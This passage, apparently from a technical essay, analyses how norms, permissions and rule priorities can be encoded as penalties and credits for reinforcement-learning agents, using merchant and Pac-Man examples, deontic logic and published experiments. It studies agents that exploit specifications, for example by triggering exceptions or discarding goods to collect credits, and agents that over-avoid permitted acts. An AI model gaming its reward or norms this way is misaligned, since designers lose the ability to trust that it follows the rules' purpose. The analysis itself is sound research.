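With r = 110 and m = 0.1, a merchant that sets out with wood expects a charge of 99 for a forbidden cut, so it cuts. Raising r to 1,000 deters it again, but then a false report in 11% of cases is enough to deter a merchant without wood from cutting the tree it is permitted to cut. Without the exception, the designer could make the charge as large as she liked without deterring permitted cuts, because no cuts would be permitted.

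The agent must also be able to tell when the exception applies. De Giacomo and colleagues allow the automaton to use features that the agent can't see, and they prove that the agent can still learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton's states. Their proof assumes that the hidden features don't help predict the next step once these are known. That assumption fails if the merchant can't see inside the pack. The narrowed automaton is always in the same state between steps, so the merchant would be penalized for some cuts and not others without seeing any difference between them.

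Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's Pac-Man experiments show a milder form of this problem. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but is permitted to eat the blue one. The researchers implement the permission with a cancelling reward rather than a narrowed guard, but the agent has to recognise the blue ghost either way. One of their two learning algorithms ate the blue ghost 1.90 times per game on average. The other ate it only 0.73 times, less than half as often as when it trained without any norms, probably because it had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. When the first algorithm learned from images, in which frightened ghosts turn pale, the number of forbidden ghosts it ate rose from 0.05 to 0.10 per game.

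A label cannot provide an exception for a circumstance that nobody foresaw. Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, notes that restraining bolts allow a violation only where the normative system provides for it, and that such systems may not cover every situation. His alternative treats norms as arising from human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

### Letting a compiler write the guards

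Much of this trouble comes from editing by hand, and a program could do the editing. The drafter would keep the norms as separate rules with priorities, and a compiler would produce the guards. For the four rules about cutting, the compiler could go through the eight combinations of has_wood, nesting and frost at a tree, apply defeasible deontic logic to each, and put the forbidden ones in the guard. Three combinations are forbidden with the frost permission as first written, and five once the drafter has restricted it. Toro Icarte and colleagues expect designers to work this way with reward machines, writing the task in a more convenient language and translating it automatically. Neufeld goes further and consults a theorem prover while the agent trains.

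A compiler never omits a guard, and it can list the rules behind each one so an auditor can see why it is there. It also reproduces the drafter's mistakes, but she can look for them in four short rules instead of one tangled condition. The number of label combinations doubles with every label, so twenty relevant labels give more than a million. A practical compiler would have to simplify the rules first or handle combinations only as they arise.

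Licences need an extra step because the logic evaluates one moment at a time. A small automaton can track the merchant's cuts and supply a label, licence_spent, which the rules use like any other label. Prohibitions that depend on the same licence can share this automaton, so the product doubles once rather than once for each prohibition.

Compiling does not remove the need for retraining or for reliable labels, and the memory still takes up states. The defence also supports the main point about permission, because the compiler has to decide which norm prevails before it can write a guard, and it does so using rules and priorities that do not appear in the costs. It has to make the same decision to write the forester's guard, and it could not derive that decision from the merchant's charges.

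## Cancelling a penalty with an equal reward

A designer can also leave the prohibition's guard unchanged and offset the penalty with a reward. The merchant then incurs a penalty for every cut, but receives an equal reward on the same step if the permission covers the cut. Neufeld and colleagues handle permissions this way in the normative restraining bolt. This is slightly odd, because they designed the bolt to avoid rewarding good behaviour.

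### Why the bolt punishes breaches

On the small map, no reward for compliance could both protect the tree and keep the merchant from loitering among the bandits, because the merchant also earned the reward wherever the prohibition did not apply. Ciabattoni and Neufeld give a traffic example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). If a car earns a reward whenever it satisfies "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop", it also earns one on an empty road, so it may learn to prolong its trip.

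A violation specification is false until the agent does something wrong, so an idle merchant gains nothing from it. But penalties alone would not give the merchant a reason to go to market. *RLVP* (2026) combines penalties for breaches with a reward for completing the task. When the penalty was the only signal, task success fell to zero in every training run. The merchant avoids this because its total reward still includes the task reward.

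Separate penalties work well for norms that add to one another. Neufeld and colleagues give their "pacifist" merchant a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload its goods during an attack. The merchant must keep moving towards the market, so it can't avoid the first dangerous area. It enters, incurs the penalty of 5, unloads, and then avoids the second area even though the route through it has more resources. This works only because the automaton resets. Otherwise, the merchant would incur the penalty of 5 on every step after the first entry, whatever it did, and entering the second area would add no further penalty.

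In this example, each norm contributes a charge of its own. A permission has to remove a charge that another norm has made.

### The exception specification

For a prohibition F(a|b), the bolt contains the pair (♢(a ∧ b), −r). For a permission P(a|b ∧ c), Neufeld and colleagues add the pair (♢(a ∧ b ∧ c), +r), whose formula is the exception specification. The merchant's two norms become

(♢(at_tree ∧ extract), −100)

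(♢(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), +100).

After 5,000 training runs on the larger map, the merchant used the permission to cut exactly one tree and obeyed the prohibition from then on.

A penalty of 100 would have been too small on the small map. With γ = 0.9, the threshold there is 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14, because the merchant gets 50 points for the wood at once and 100 for unloading it six steps later. If the tree were seven steps from the market, the threshold would be 97.8, and a penalty of 100 would be enough.

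To see why the device works, write [x] for 1 when x is true and 0 when it is false. On any step, the two pairs together contribute

−r[a ∧ b] + r[a ∧ b ∧ c] = −r[a ∧ b ∧ ¬c].

The right-hand side is the charge under the narrowed guard, which for the merchant is at_tree ∧ extract ∧ has_wood. The two designs give the same reward on every step, so every policy has the same value under both for any discount factor. The exception adds a negative cost, so the argument that extra costs can only shrink the set of free runs does not apply.

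The penalty and reward cancel correctly only if the two amounts are equal, the two formulas are evaluated on the same step, and the exception holds only when the prohibition's formula holds. If the designer forgets to write "extract" in the exception, the merchant earns 100 just for standing at a tree with an empty pack, which brings back the loitering that the bolt was meant to prevent. Both automata must also reset. Otherwise, a single permitted cut would leave both in their final states, where −100 and +100 cancel on every later step, and the merchant could keep cutting without a net penalty.

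*RLVP* also uses a credit, but to reward compliant behaviour, because a penalty only teaches the agent what to avoid. Agents trained without this "fulfillment credit" learned to comply more slowly and less stably. The credit in the restraining bolt should instead leave the permitted cut worth exactly as much to the merchant as if no norm existed.

The advantage of the cancelling reward over a narrowed guard is that the permission remains a separate entry. An auditor who sees −100 and +100 on the same step knows that the merchant used a permission, and a designer can remove the permission by deleting one line. However, the entry doesn't quite fit the formal definition of a normative restraining bolt, because its reward is positive and Neufeld and colleagues define the bolt as a set of specifications that all have negative rewards.

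### Switching a permission on at step 15

The separate entry is useful when the rules change during a run. In the 2025 version of the bolt, Neufeld and colleagues learn a separate estimate Q_i for each norm, and at step t the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + Σ r_i · f(φ_i, t) · Q_i(s, a).

Here Q is the estimate for the task. Q_i is an estimate of how often the formula φ_i will come true from now on, discounted and negated. The switch f is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 otherwise.

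In their test case, the prohibition on cutting has a weight of 88.1, which their algorithm calculated, and the permission has a weight of −88.1. The permission is switched off for the first 15 steps. The merchant reaches its first tree during those steps and leaves it alone. It cuts the second tree once the permission is active, and afterwards it obeys the prohibition. Narrowing the guard instead would have required retraining. The exception has its own estimates, so if the agent learned them in advance, the designer only has to turn them on.

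The switch depends only on the present step, which limits how well the merchant can plan. At step 10, the formula leaves out every credit the merchant could earn after step 15. If the estimates come from training with the permission in force, the prohibition's estimate still includes the charge for a cut that the merchant would make at step 16. With γ = 0.9, that charge lowers the value of the route by 46.8 points at step 10, so the merchant may avoid a tree that it would be allowed to cut when it arrived. A designer can prevent this by adding a step counter to the state, but this makes the learning problem larger.

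The permission also falls outside the main guarantee of the 2025 version. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if it is optimal for every norm's own objective, and they prove that any such policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. But they count a violation whenever the prohibition's formula comes true, which includes permitted cuts, so a merchant minimises this count alone by never cutting anything. If the exception specification were treated as another violation specification, a maximally compliant policy would use the permission as little as possible. The definitions exclude this by requiring positive weights. A designer can bring the permission within the theorem by subtracting the exception count from the violation count and treating the difference as a single objective. This again gives the narrowed guard, and the permission can no longer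 be turned on or off separately.

### When the two amounts do not match

In each of these experiments, one permission lifts one prohibition. Larger sets of rules can break the cancellation in several ways. The cases below are derived from the reward formula, not observed in experiments. They assume a penalty of 100 and γ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose the code contains the permission to cut without wood and another permission to cut in a frost.

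| The merchant cuts a tree | Prohibition | No-wood permission | Frost permission | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with wood, mild weather | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| without wood, mild weather | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| with wood, frost | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| without wood, frost | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |

In the last row, the merchant gains a net reward of 100 for an act that the general rule forbids and two exceptions merely permit. Suppose a further ban, on cutting trees with nests, also carries a penalty of 100 and outranks both permissions. A merchant without wood that cuts such a tree in a frost receives two penalties and two rewards, so its net penalty is zero even though the act is forbidden.

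The simplest fix is to merge the permissions into one exception specification, ♢(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ (¬has_wood ∨ frost)), which can give only one credit per step. A designer who wants to keep the permissions separate could add a correction of −100 for steps when both apply. But with five permissions, there are 26 combinations of two or more, and each needs its own correction.

A second failure occurs when the prohibition is repealed. In the 2025 version, this means setting the prohibition's switch to 0. If the permission's switch stays at 1, the merchant receives a reward of 88.1 for every cut it makes without wood. It will then detour to trees whose wood isn't worth the trip, even though the repeal only made cutting legal. The same problem affects a permission issued before any prohibition exists. An express permission to take ore should change nothing while ore is unregulated, but a reward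 for taking it would create an incentive. The reward should therefore be active only while both switches are 1. The permission and the prohibition should also share one stored weight. Otherwise, a designer who raises the prohibition's weight from 88.1 to 110 but forgets to update the permission's leaves a penalty of 21.9 on every permitted cut.

Because of discounting, a reward that arrives after the penalty does not fully cancel it. Suppose merchants may cut a tree if they report it afterwards, and a merchant reports on the next step. The penalty of 100 counts in full, but the reward is worth only 90 at the time of the cut, which leaves a residue of 10. If the report comes ten steps after the cut, the residue is 65.1, and if the run ends before the report, it is the full 100. The residue grows with the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, a delay of two steps leaves a residue of 190, enough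 to deter the merchant on the small map from a cut that the rules permit. When the delay is always n steps, the designer can raise the reward to r/γⁿ, which is 111.1 for a penalty of 100 and a delay of one step. When the delay varies, it is better to have the automaton record the cut and postpone the penalty until the time for reporting has run out, adjusting its size for the delay.

A single fixed credit also can't match two prohibitions with different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 100 for cutting and 40 for all extraction after sundown, and the frost permission lifts both bans. With a credit of 100, a cut in a frost has no net penalty by day but a penalty of 40 after sundown. A credit of 140 removes the penalty after sundown but gives the merchant a net reward of 40 for cutting by day. The designer therefore needs one exception specification per prohibition, which removes the saving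 over editing each prohibition's guard.

Surplus credits cause a further problem in a constrained Markov decision process. In a plain sum of penalties, earning a surplus doesn't reduce the penalty for an unrelated breach, which still lowers the total by 100. Under a budget, the surplus can offset the breach, so a budget of zero rules out breaches only when costs are never negative. Suppose every violation costs 1, every credit subtracts 1, and the budget is zero. A merchant without wood who cuts a tree in a frost ends up with a cost of −1, because two permissions apply and each gives a credit. The merchant can then cut a tree with a full pack in mild weather, which is a breach, and still be within budget with a total of 0.

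*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) discusses a related kind of offsetting. When researchers measure how far a learner exceeds its constraint during training, they can let runs below the limit make up for runs above it, or use a stricter measure that does not allow this. The stricter measure wouldn't help here, since the merchant offsets one act with another in the same run. Giving each prohibition its own budget isn't enough either, because both acts concern the ban on cutting. The designer has to keep the cost of every step at zero or above.

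### A credit that cannot exceed its charge

One formula deals with most of these failures. For prohibition i, let v_i be 1 if the step matches the prohibition, and let e_ij be 1 if permission j covers it. The charge is

r_i · max(0, v_i − Σ_j e_ij).

Overlapping permissions now give max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. Repealing the prohibition sets v_i to 0, so the penalty is 0 even if a permission remains active. Each prohibition keeps its own weight, and no step produces a surplus that could offset the penalty for another breach.

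Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses a similar limit. His function C is −1 when the agent fails to comply with a norm on a given step and 0 otherwise. D is −1 when something defeats the norm, meaning that an exception suspends it, and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is

V = min(0, C − D).

Breaching a norm in force gives −1, and breaching a defeated norm gives 0. If the norm is defeated and the agent complies anyway, C − D is +1, but the minimum reduces it to 0. Alcaraz needs this limit because D stays at −1 while the norm is defeated, whatever the agent does. Without it, an agent that complied throughout a frost would get +1 on every step.

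The limit makes the problem with late credits worse. The merchant incurs a charge of 100 when it cuts. A credit on the next step has no charge to cancel, so the limit reduces it to 0, and the residue rises from 10 to 100.

The formula also loses the simplicity that made the cancelling reward attractive. A program can't calculate the maximum by adding up independent entries. It has to evaluate each prohibition together with the permissions that limit it, so someone must first record which permissions limit which prohibitions. With that information, the designer could write the narrowed guard directly.

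### The blue ghost

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tried the restraining bolt in a much larger setting in 2026. Their Pac-Man moves through a maze with 55 food pellets worth 10 points each and wins another 500 points by eating them all. It loses a point per step and 500 points if one of the two ghosts catches it. The maze also has two power pellets, each of which frightens the ghosts for a while. Pac-Man gets 200 points for eating a frightened ghost and can eat up to four per game.

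Under the "vegan" rules, Pac-Man must not eat either ghost. The "vegetarian" rules add an explicit permission to eat the blue one, with the exception specification ♢eat_blue. The researchers trained agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change. The table gives averages per game over 20 separately trained policies, each evaluated for 10,000 games.

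| Agent | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Blue ghosts eaten with permission | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, vegan rules | 0.009 | – | 93.1% | 869 |
| PPO, vegan rules | 0.005 | – | 89.2% | 839 |
| DQN, vegetarian rules | 0.053 | 1.905 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| PPO, vegetarian rules | 0.024 | 0.733 | 87.7% | 963 |
| DQN, vegetarian rules, learning from images | 0.101 | 1.578 | 89.8% | 1,176 |

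Without any norms, the DQN agents ate 1.85 blue ghosts per game and scored 1,490, and the PPO agents ate 1.82 and scored 1,498. Both ate about as many orange ghosts as blue ones.

For DQN, the permission had almost exactly the intended effect. Its agents ate as many blue ghosts as they would have without norms and very few orange ones. They scored 345 points more than under the vegan rules, roughly the value of 1.9 ghosts after allowing for a slightly lower share of wins. The PPO agents ate about 1.1 fewer blue ghosts per game than in their own baseline and lost over 200 points as a result. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report an increase of nearly 5% for DQN and a decrease of more than 60% for PPO. Those percentages fit only if each algorithm is compared with the other's baseline. Against their own baselines, the changes are 2.7% and 59.6%.

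The researchers suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. If an agent is unsure of a ghost's colour, a large penalty makes it sensible to leave the ghost alone. The search for suitable penalties gave 1,637 for the vegan rules. With that penalty, a 12.2% chance that the ghost is orange is enough to outweigh the 200 points for eating it.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added a duty to eat some ghost before the score reaches 100. PPO then ate 1.79 blue ghosts per game, so it could learn to hunt them, but the number of forbidden ghosts it ate rose from 0.02 to 0.40. The choice of penalty could instead explain PPO's limited use of the permission. The researchers tuned the penalty for the vegetarian rules with DQN and reused it for PPO, and a penalty tuned for PPO might have led it to use the permission more.

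The cancellation itself probably didn't cause the problem. Both formulas refer to the same event, so if the reward equals the penalty, PPO received the same net rewards as it would have under a narrowed guard. The one possible exception is a step on which Pac-Man eats both ghosts. The prohibition covers "blue or orange" in a single formula, so it produces only one penalty. The reward for eating the blue ghost cancels that penalty, and Pac-Man eats the orange ghost without a penalty. A separate prohibition for each colour would fix this.

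DQN made both kinds of error more often when it learned from images. The researchers converted the images to greyscale before training, so the network had to distinguish the pale, frightened ghosts by shade alone.

### Is an unused permission a failure?

If compliance is all that matters, PPO did better than DQN under the vegetarian rules, because it ate fewer than half as many forbidden ghosts, and leaving blue ghosts alone didn't break any rules.

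Alcaraz might even count the restraint as a merit. He worries about norm avoidance, in which an agent follows the wording of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. He describes a Pac-Man that may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, this Pac-Man has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. Even if an outside cause suspends a norm, he wants the agent to comply whenever it can still reach its goal by doing so. Pac-Man can clear the maze without eating any ghosts, as the vegan agents did in about nine games out of ten.

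Similarly, the merchant could throw away a load of wood and cut another tree while its pack is empty. It would get 50 points for the new load and still have one load to sell. Ignoring discounting, this increases its total reward whenever the game's punishment for unloading away from the market is below 50 points. A narrowed guard creates the same incentive because it gives the same rewards.

Alcaraz's standard suits permissions meant for emergencies, but it seems too strict for the blue ghost, because nothing in the vegetarian rules suggests that eating it is a last resort. Neufeld and colleagues want agents that pursue their own goals as well as they can within the norms. By that standard, PPO needlessly gave up 200 points a game by not eating the blue ghost, which the rules did not forbid.

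Sometimes other people depend on an agent using a permission. Alcaraz mentions a self-driving car that should stay off the pavement but may have to drive onto it to let a fire engine pass. If the car waits in the road because it never learned to use the exception, somebody's house may burn down. That doesn't make leaving a permission unused a breach. If the car must make way, the drafter should have written an obligation, with its own penalty for failing to move.

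An unused permission is better treated as evidence about what the agent has learned. If using it would bring no reward, the agent has no reason to use it, and nothing has gone wrong. If using it would bring 200 points and the agent holds back, the agent has probably not learned to distinguish the permitted act from the forbidden one, or the penalty is still affecting both.

Violation counts don't show whether an agent uses the permission. An agent trained under the vegan rules, which don't include the permission, would still do very well on a count of vegetarian violations, with at most 0.009 per game. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also compare their agents with two earlier methods that rely on planning. These scored 1,139 and 900 under the vegetarian rules, with 0.03 and 0.05 violations per game, but the comparison doesn't include how often either method used the permission. It helps to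 compare an agent's rate of permitted acts with the rate in agents trained without norms. A much lower rate suggests that the penalty still deters permitted acts, and a much higher one suggests that the agent is acting to collect the credit. DQN's small increase, from 1.85 to 1.90, may instead occur because an agent that ignores the orange ghost has more time to catch the blue one.

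## Priority relations between rules

Writing r2 > r1 means that the merchant's permission (r2) overrides the ban on cutting trees (r1), so a merchant without wood does not violate the ban by cutting one. A designer can also rank two norms by giving them different penalties, such as 500 and 110. If they conflict, the agent obeys the norm with the larger penalty, but it still violates the other and loses 110 points. Both arrangements are called "priority", and they usually lead to the same act in a single conflict. However, only the second counts the losing norm as violated, and this difference changes what a learning agent does long before any conflict occurs.

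### Cancelled and overshadowed obligations

Deontic logicians met the same ambiguity in the 1990s. In *Cancelling and overshadowing* (1995), van der Torre and Tan call an obligation cancelled when other obligations override it and overshadowed when somebody violates it. In *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997), van der Torre explains the difference by comparing obligations with assumptions about what is normal. Birds normally fly, but we drop that assumption entirely for a particular bird once we know it can't. A violated obligation stays in force, although it no longer guides what anyone does next. If somebody robs you, it is still true that they should not have, and they still have to pay the fine.

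In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (1999), van der Torre and Tan apply the distinction to regulations for cottages:

1. There should be no fence around the cottage.
2. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
3. If there is a fence, it should be white.

Suppose an inspector finds a white fence. If there is a cliff, the second rule cancels the first and the owner has violated nothing. If there is no cliff, the owner has violated the first rule. The third rule doesn't excuse him, because it only specifies what to do about a fence that should not be there. Van der Torre and Tan hold that breaking a rule counts as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides that rule. Their reason, which comes from law, is that criminals should have as few opportunities as possible to claim that their conduct was exceptional.

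The logic ranks possible situations in two ways, from better to worse and from more to less normal. The first rule makes situations with a fence worse than situations without one. The second rule contradicts this for cottages next to cliffs, so the logic treats those cottages as less normal and corrects the better-to-worse ranking for them. An owner has violated a duty if he has ruled out a better situation that was at least as normal and in which everything beyond his control was the same. An owner who has a fence but no cliff has therefore violated a duty, because he could have left the fence out, but an owner with a fence next to a cliff has not, because he can't move the cliff and having no fence there would have been worse.

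Adding up penalties loses this distinction. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a fence, 50 for a missing fence next to a cliff, and 5 for a fence of the wrong colour.

| Cottage | Under the regulations | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No cliff, no fence | lawful | 0 |
| No cliff, white fence | violation | 10 |
| Cliff, white fence | lawful | 10 |
| Cliff, no fence | violation | 50 |

At each cottage, the lawful option has the lowest penalty, so an owner who minimises his penalties builds a fence exactly where he should. But the lawful white fence carries the same penalty as the unlawful one. Someone still choosing a cottage would therefore avoid the cliff, where he loses at least 10 points whatever he does, even though the regulations don't discourage anyone from living there.

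### Learning to stay away from emergencies

Like the person choosing a cottage, a learning agent often determines by its earlier moves which conflicts it will face. Suppose two roads lead to the market, and the forest road is worth 10 points more to the merchant. On one in five trips along it, the merchant finds an injured traveller and has to cut down a tree to make a stretcher. Its pack is already full of wood, so the ban on cutting applies, but the duty to help outranks the ban. The penalty is 500 points for refusing to help and 110 for cutting. For simplicity, there is no discounting.

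A merchant that meets the traveller cuts the tree and loses 110 points instead of 500, so the penalties lead to the intended choice in that situation. Over many trips, though, the forest road incurs an average of 22 points in penalties and earns only 10 extra points. The merchant therefore learns to take the other road, where it breaks neither norm but doesn't help the traveller.

Raising the penalty for refusing to 5,000 changes nothing, because a merchant on the other road never refuses anyone. Lowering the cutting penalty below 50 would bring the merchant back to the forest, but on the small map the penalty has to exceed 103.14 to deter ordinary cutting, so no single penalty can achieve both. If the duty to help instead exempts the merchant from the ban on cutting, cutting for the stretcher carries no penalty, and the merchant takes the forest road and helps whoever it meets.

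A strict ranking makes the avoidance worse. A lexicographic order ranks policies by the most important norm first and uses each later item only to break ties. The agent's own reward normally comes last. The other road involves no violations, while the forest road sometimes involves a breach of the lower norm. The other road therefore ranks higher, even if the merchant would meet a traveller only once in a million trips and the forest road were far more profitable.

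Sometimes a designer wants a lasting penalty. Van der Torre and Tan distinguish cancelled obligations from prima facie obligations, a concept that goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross in 1930 (not Alf Ross, who doubted that permissions are norms). If you have to break a promise to prevent a disaster, the promise no longer determines what you should do, but it remains in force as a prima facie obligation. A merchant that loses points for every broken promise, however good its excuse, learns to be careful about what it promises, which seems right. But if a car is permitted to drive onto the pavement to let a fire engine pass, a penalty for doing so might wrongly teach it to avoid streets near fire stations. So the penalty should remain if the agent ought to plan ahead to avoid the situation, and otherwise the agent needs an exemption.

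### Suspending a norm for a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, built a planner for agents that cannot obey all their norms. Each norm has a weight and a temporal formula, which an automaton tracks. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

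Their test agent is a vacuum-cleaning robot with up to four norms, which are to keep all rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and not let humans get injured (40,000). In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The cost of waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, far less than the 200 for damage, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor, and a human enters the room with probability 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for a single step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

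In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone. Interrupting has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After that, the robot can leave the glass where it is forever, which costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. This result depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.995, the total would be 203.98, and vacuuming would have the lower cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether the wrongness of future violations should be discounted.

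Kasenberg and Scheutz start from a logical principle that treats suspending a norm as making an exception. When two obligations conflict and one is stronger, the principle permits the agent to break the weaker. Their planner's costs don't reflect this permission. The robot that vacuums the glass is permitted to damage itself, yet it incurs the full cost of 200. Given a choice of houses to clean, it would have a reason to prefer one where nobody breaks glasses, even if that house's owner needed the robot less.

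The method requires a complete model of the environment, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each ordinary action has 16 versions. The designer also has to choose the weights, although Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, later proposed a way to learn them from demonstrations of good behaviour.

### Turning a ranking into penalties

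Designers usually know which of two norms matters more, but not by how much. The ordered normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets them state only the ranking and calculates the penalties from it.

Each norm becomes a separate objective, with a reward of −1 whenever the agent violates it. A policy's value V_i for norm i is therefore minus the expected discounted number of violations. The designer then puts the norms in a total order, from most to least important. The target is a policy that does as well as possible on the first norm, then as well as possible on the second among the policies that remain, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, even if the norms conflict.

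Next, a program has to find penalties that make an ordinary learner choose this policy. It uses convex hull value iteration, an algorithm by Barrett and Narayanan that finds every policy that is best for some choice of penalties. With a single norm, one can draw this. If r is the penalty, each policy's total is a straight line,

task value − r × discounted number of violations,

and the algorithm keeps the policies whose lines are highest for some r. On the small map without the permission, the lines are 75.4 for taking only ore, 143.0 − 0.66r for taking ore and wood, and −10.3 for staying with the bandits. Taking ore and wood is best at low penalties and taking only ore at high ones. Staying with the bandits is never best, so the algorithm drops it.

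Finally, a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints, finds the smallest sufficient penalties:

minimise r_1 + … + r_N

subject to w · V^{π*} ≥ w · V^π + ε for every other policy π on the hull, with every r_i > 0.

Here w is the list of penalties followed by a 1 for the task reward, V^π lists the values of policy π in the same order, π* is the target policy, and ε is a small margin. On the small map, the only constraint is 75.4 ≥ 143.0 − 0.66r + ε. The solution is a penalty r just above 103.14, the threshold from the first section. The designer then trains the agent with these penalties in the usual way.

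Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a merchant with two conflicting norms. The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market passes through one. With only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circles near its home until the run ends. With both norms, it goes through the first dangerous area and avoids the second, although the route through the second has more resources. The calculated penalties are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area.

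The more important norm has the smaller penalty because a penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain from the violation. The lower norm needs a large penalty because breaking it a second time would bring the merchant more wood and ore. The task reward already draws the merchant to the market, so the higher norm probably needs only a small penalty. The same prohibition on dangerous areas receives a penalty of just 2.9 in another test, where the environment forces the merchant towards the market and the other norm is to unload its goods if bandits attack.

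An auditor therefore can't infer the ranking from the penalties, as she could from the robot's weights, which its designers chose to express importance. The penalties also depend on the map. If somebody added a rich vein of ore behind the second dangerous area, a penalty of 57.5 might no longer keep the merchant out, even though the ranking had not changed. Different penalties can produce the same policy, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler later found when they searched for penalties in the merchant's game by trial and error.

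The calculation takes a lot of time and memory because the hull can contain as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and the automata multiply the number of states. For the two norms in the conflict, finding the penalties took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and less than 256 GB of memory. The program has to do this only once, before training.

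The merchant that crosses the first dangerous area still incurs the penalty of 57.5. In van der Torre and Tan's terms, the duty to reach the market overshadows the prohibition without cancelling it. The drafter may want this, since the merchant should visit dangerous areas as little as possible.

### Where would a permission go?

Every item in the order is a count that the agent minimises. If a designer tries to handle the merchant's permission by ranking it above the ban on cutting, as r2 > r1 does, it is not obvious what to do with the count of permitted cuts. The table shows what follows from the definition of the order if the designer asks the merchant to minimise or maximise this count.

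| Instruction for permitted cuts | Ranked above the ban | Ranked below the ban |
|---|---|---|
| As few as possible | merchant never cuts | merchant never cuts |
| As many as possible | merchant cuts at every chance, and throws wood away to cut again | merchant never cuts |

Three of the arrangements either turn the permission into a second prohibition or give it no effect, and the fourth turns it into a command. None of them produces a merchant that cuts a tree when the wood is worth having and otherwise leaves it alone. Every cut violates the ban, even a permitted one, so ranking the ban first rules out all cutting.

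Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by leaving the permission out of the calculation. Their linear program computes a penalty for the ban alone, and they add the cancelling reward by hand because the program allows only positive penalties. The order does work if the designer first removes the permitted cuts from the ban's count. But the designer has then already decided that the permission prevails, and the order ranks only the rest of the ban against other norms.

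### The car in the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler raised a different objection to strict orders in 2026. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. The probability of a collision is zero in the garage and slightly above zero on the road. Under a lexicographic order, lower-ranked considerations matter only when the options tie on collisions, so the car stays in the garage even if its passenger wants to go somewhere.

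The calculated penalties would reproduce this. If a trip is worth 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, a penalty above 10 million keeps the car at home. The program would find a penalty at least that large, because the ranking requires it. An exemption would not help, since nobody wants to permit collisions. The designer has to accept a small risk of violating the norm while keeping it in force, and for this numerical weights have an advantage over both strict orders and exceptions.

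Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore score each policy with a softer measure:

ζ = E[G]/G_max + Σ b^{w(i)} · E[(M_i − v_i)/M_i].

G is the agent's score and G_max the highest possible score. For norm i, v_i is the number of violations in a run, M_i the largest possible number, and w(i) the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. The base b sets how much more a norm counts than a norm one rank below. At b = 10, avoiding one percentage point of violations of a norm counts as much as avoiding ten points for a norm one rank below. As b grows, the measure approaches a strict order. At b = 1, all norms and the score count equally.

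In the garage example, the measure can favour driving over staying at home, but the designer still has to decide how much risk a trip is worth when choosing b. Suppose collisions are the only norm, with rank 1 and at most one collision per trip, and a successful trip earns 90% of the highest score. Staying at home scores b. Driving with collision probability q scores 0.9 + b(1 − q), which is better whenever q < 0.9/b. With b = 10, the value in most of the Pac-Man experiments, the car would set out even if it had an 8% chance of crashing. To limit the risk to one in a million, b would have to be 900,000.

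The agent never observes ζ. For each set of norms, a search program runs 100 trials. Each trial trains five policies with one combination of penalties between 50 and 5,000, and the program keeps the combination whose policies score best. The trained agent still receives ordinary penalties, so it loses points for violating a norm even when a higher-priority norm overrides it.

In one Pac-Man conflict, the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 outranks a ban on eating ghosts, so an agent that cannot satisfy both should break the ban. Agents trained with PPO broke the duty in 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 forbidden ghosts per game, close to the one needed to fulfill the duty. Adding a permission to eat the blue ghost let an agent satisfy both norms, and the number of forbidden ghosts eaten fell to 0.40 per game.

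The researchers used this last set of norms to test how sensitive the results are to b. As b increased, the agents obeyed the duty only slightly more often but broke the lower-ranked ban much more often, and their score rose. This trade-off supports the case against strict orders. However, the test reused policies from a search optimized for b = 10, and a new search at a higher b might have found penalties that led the agents to break the ban less often.

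### Violations that values excuse

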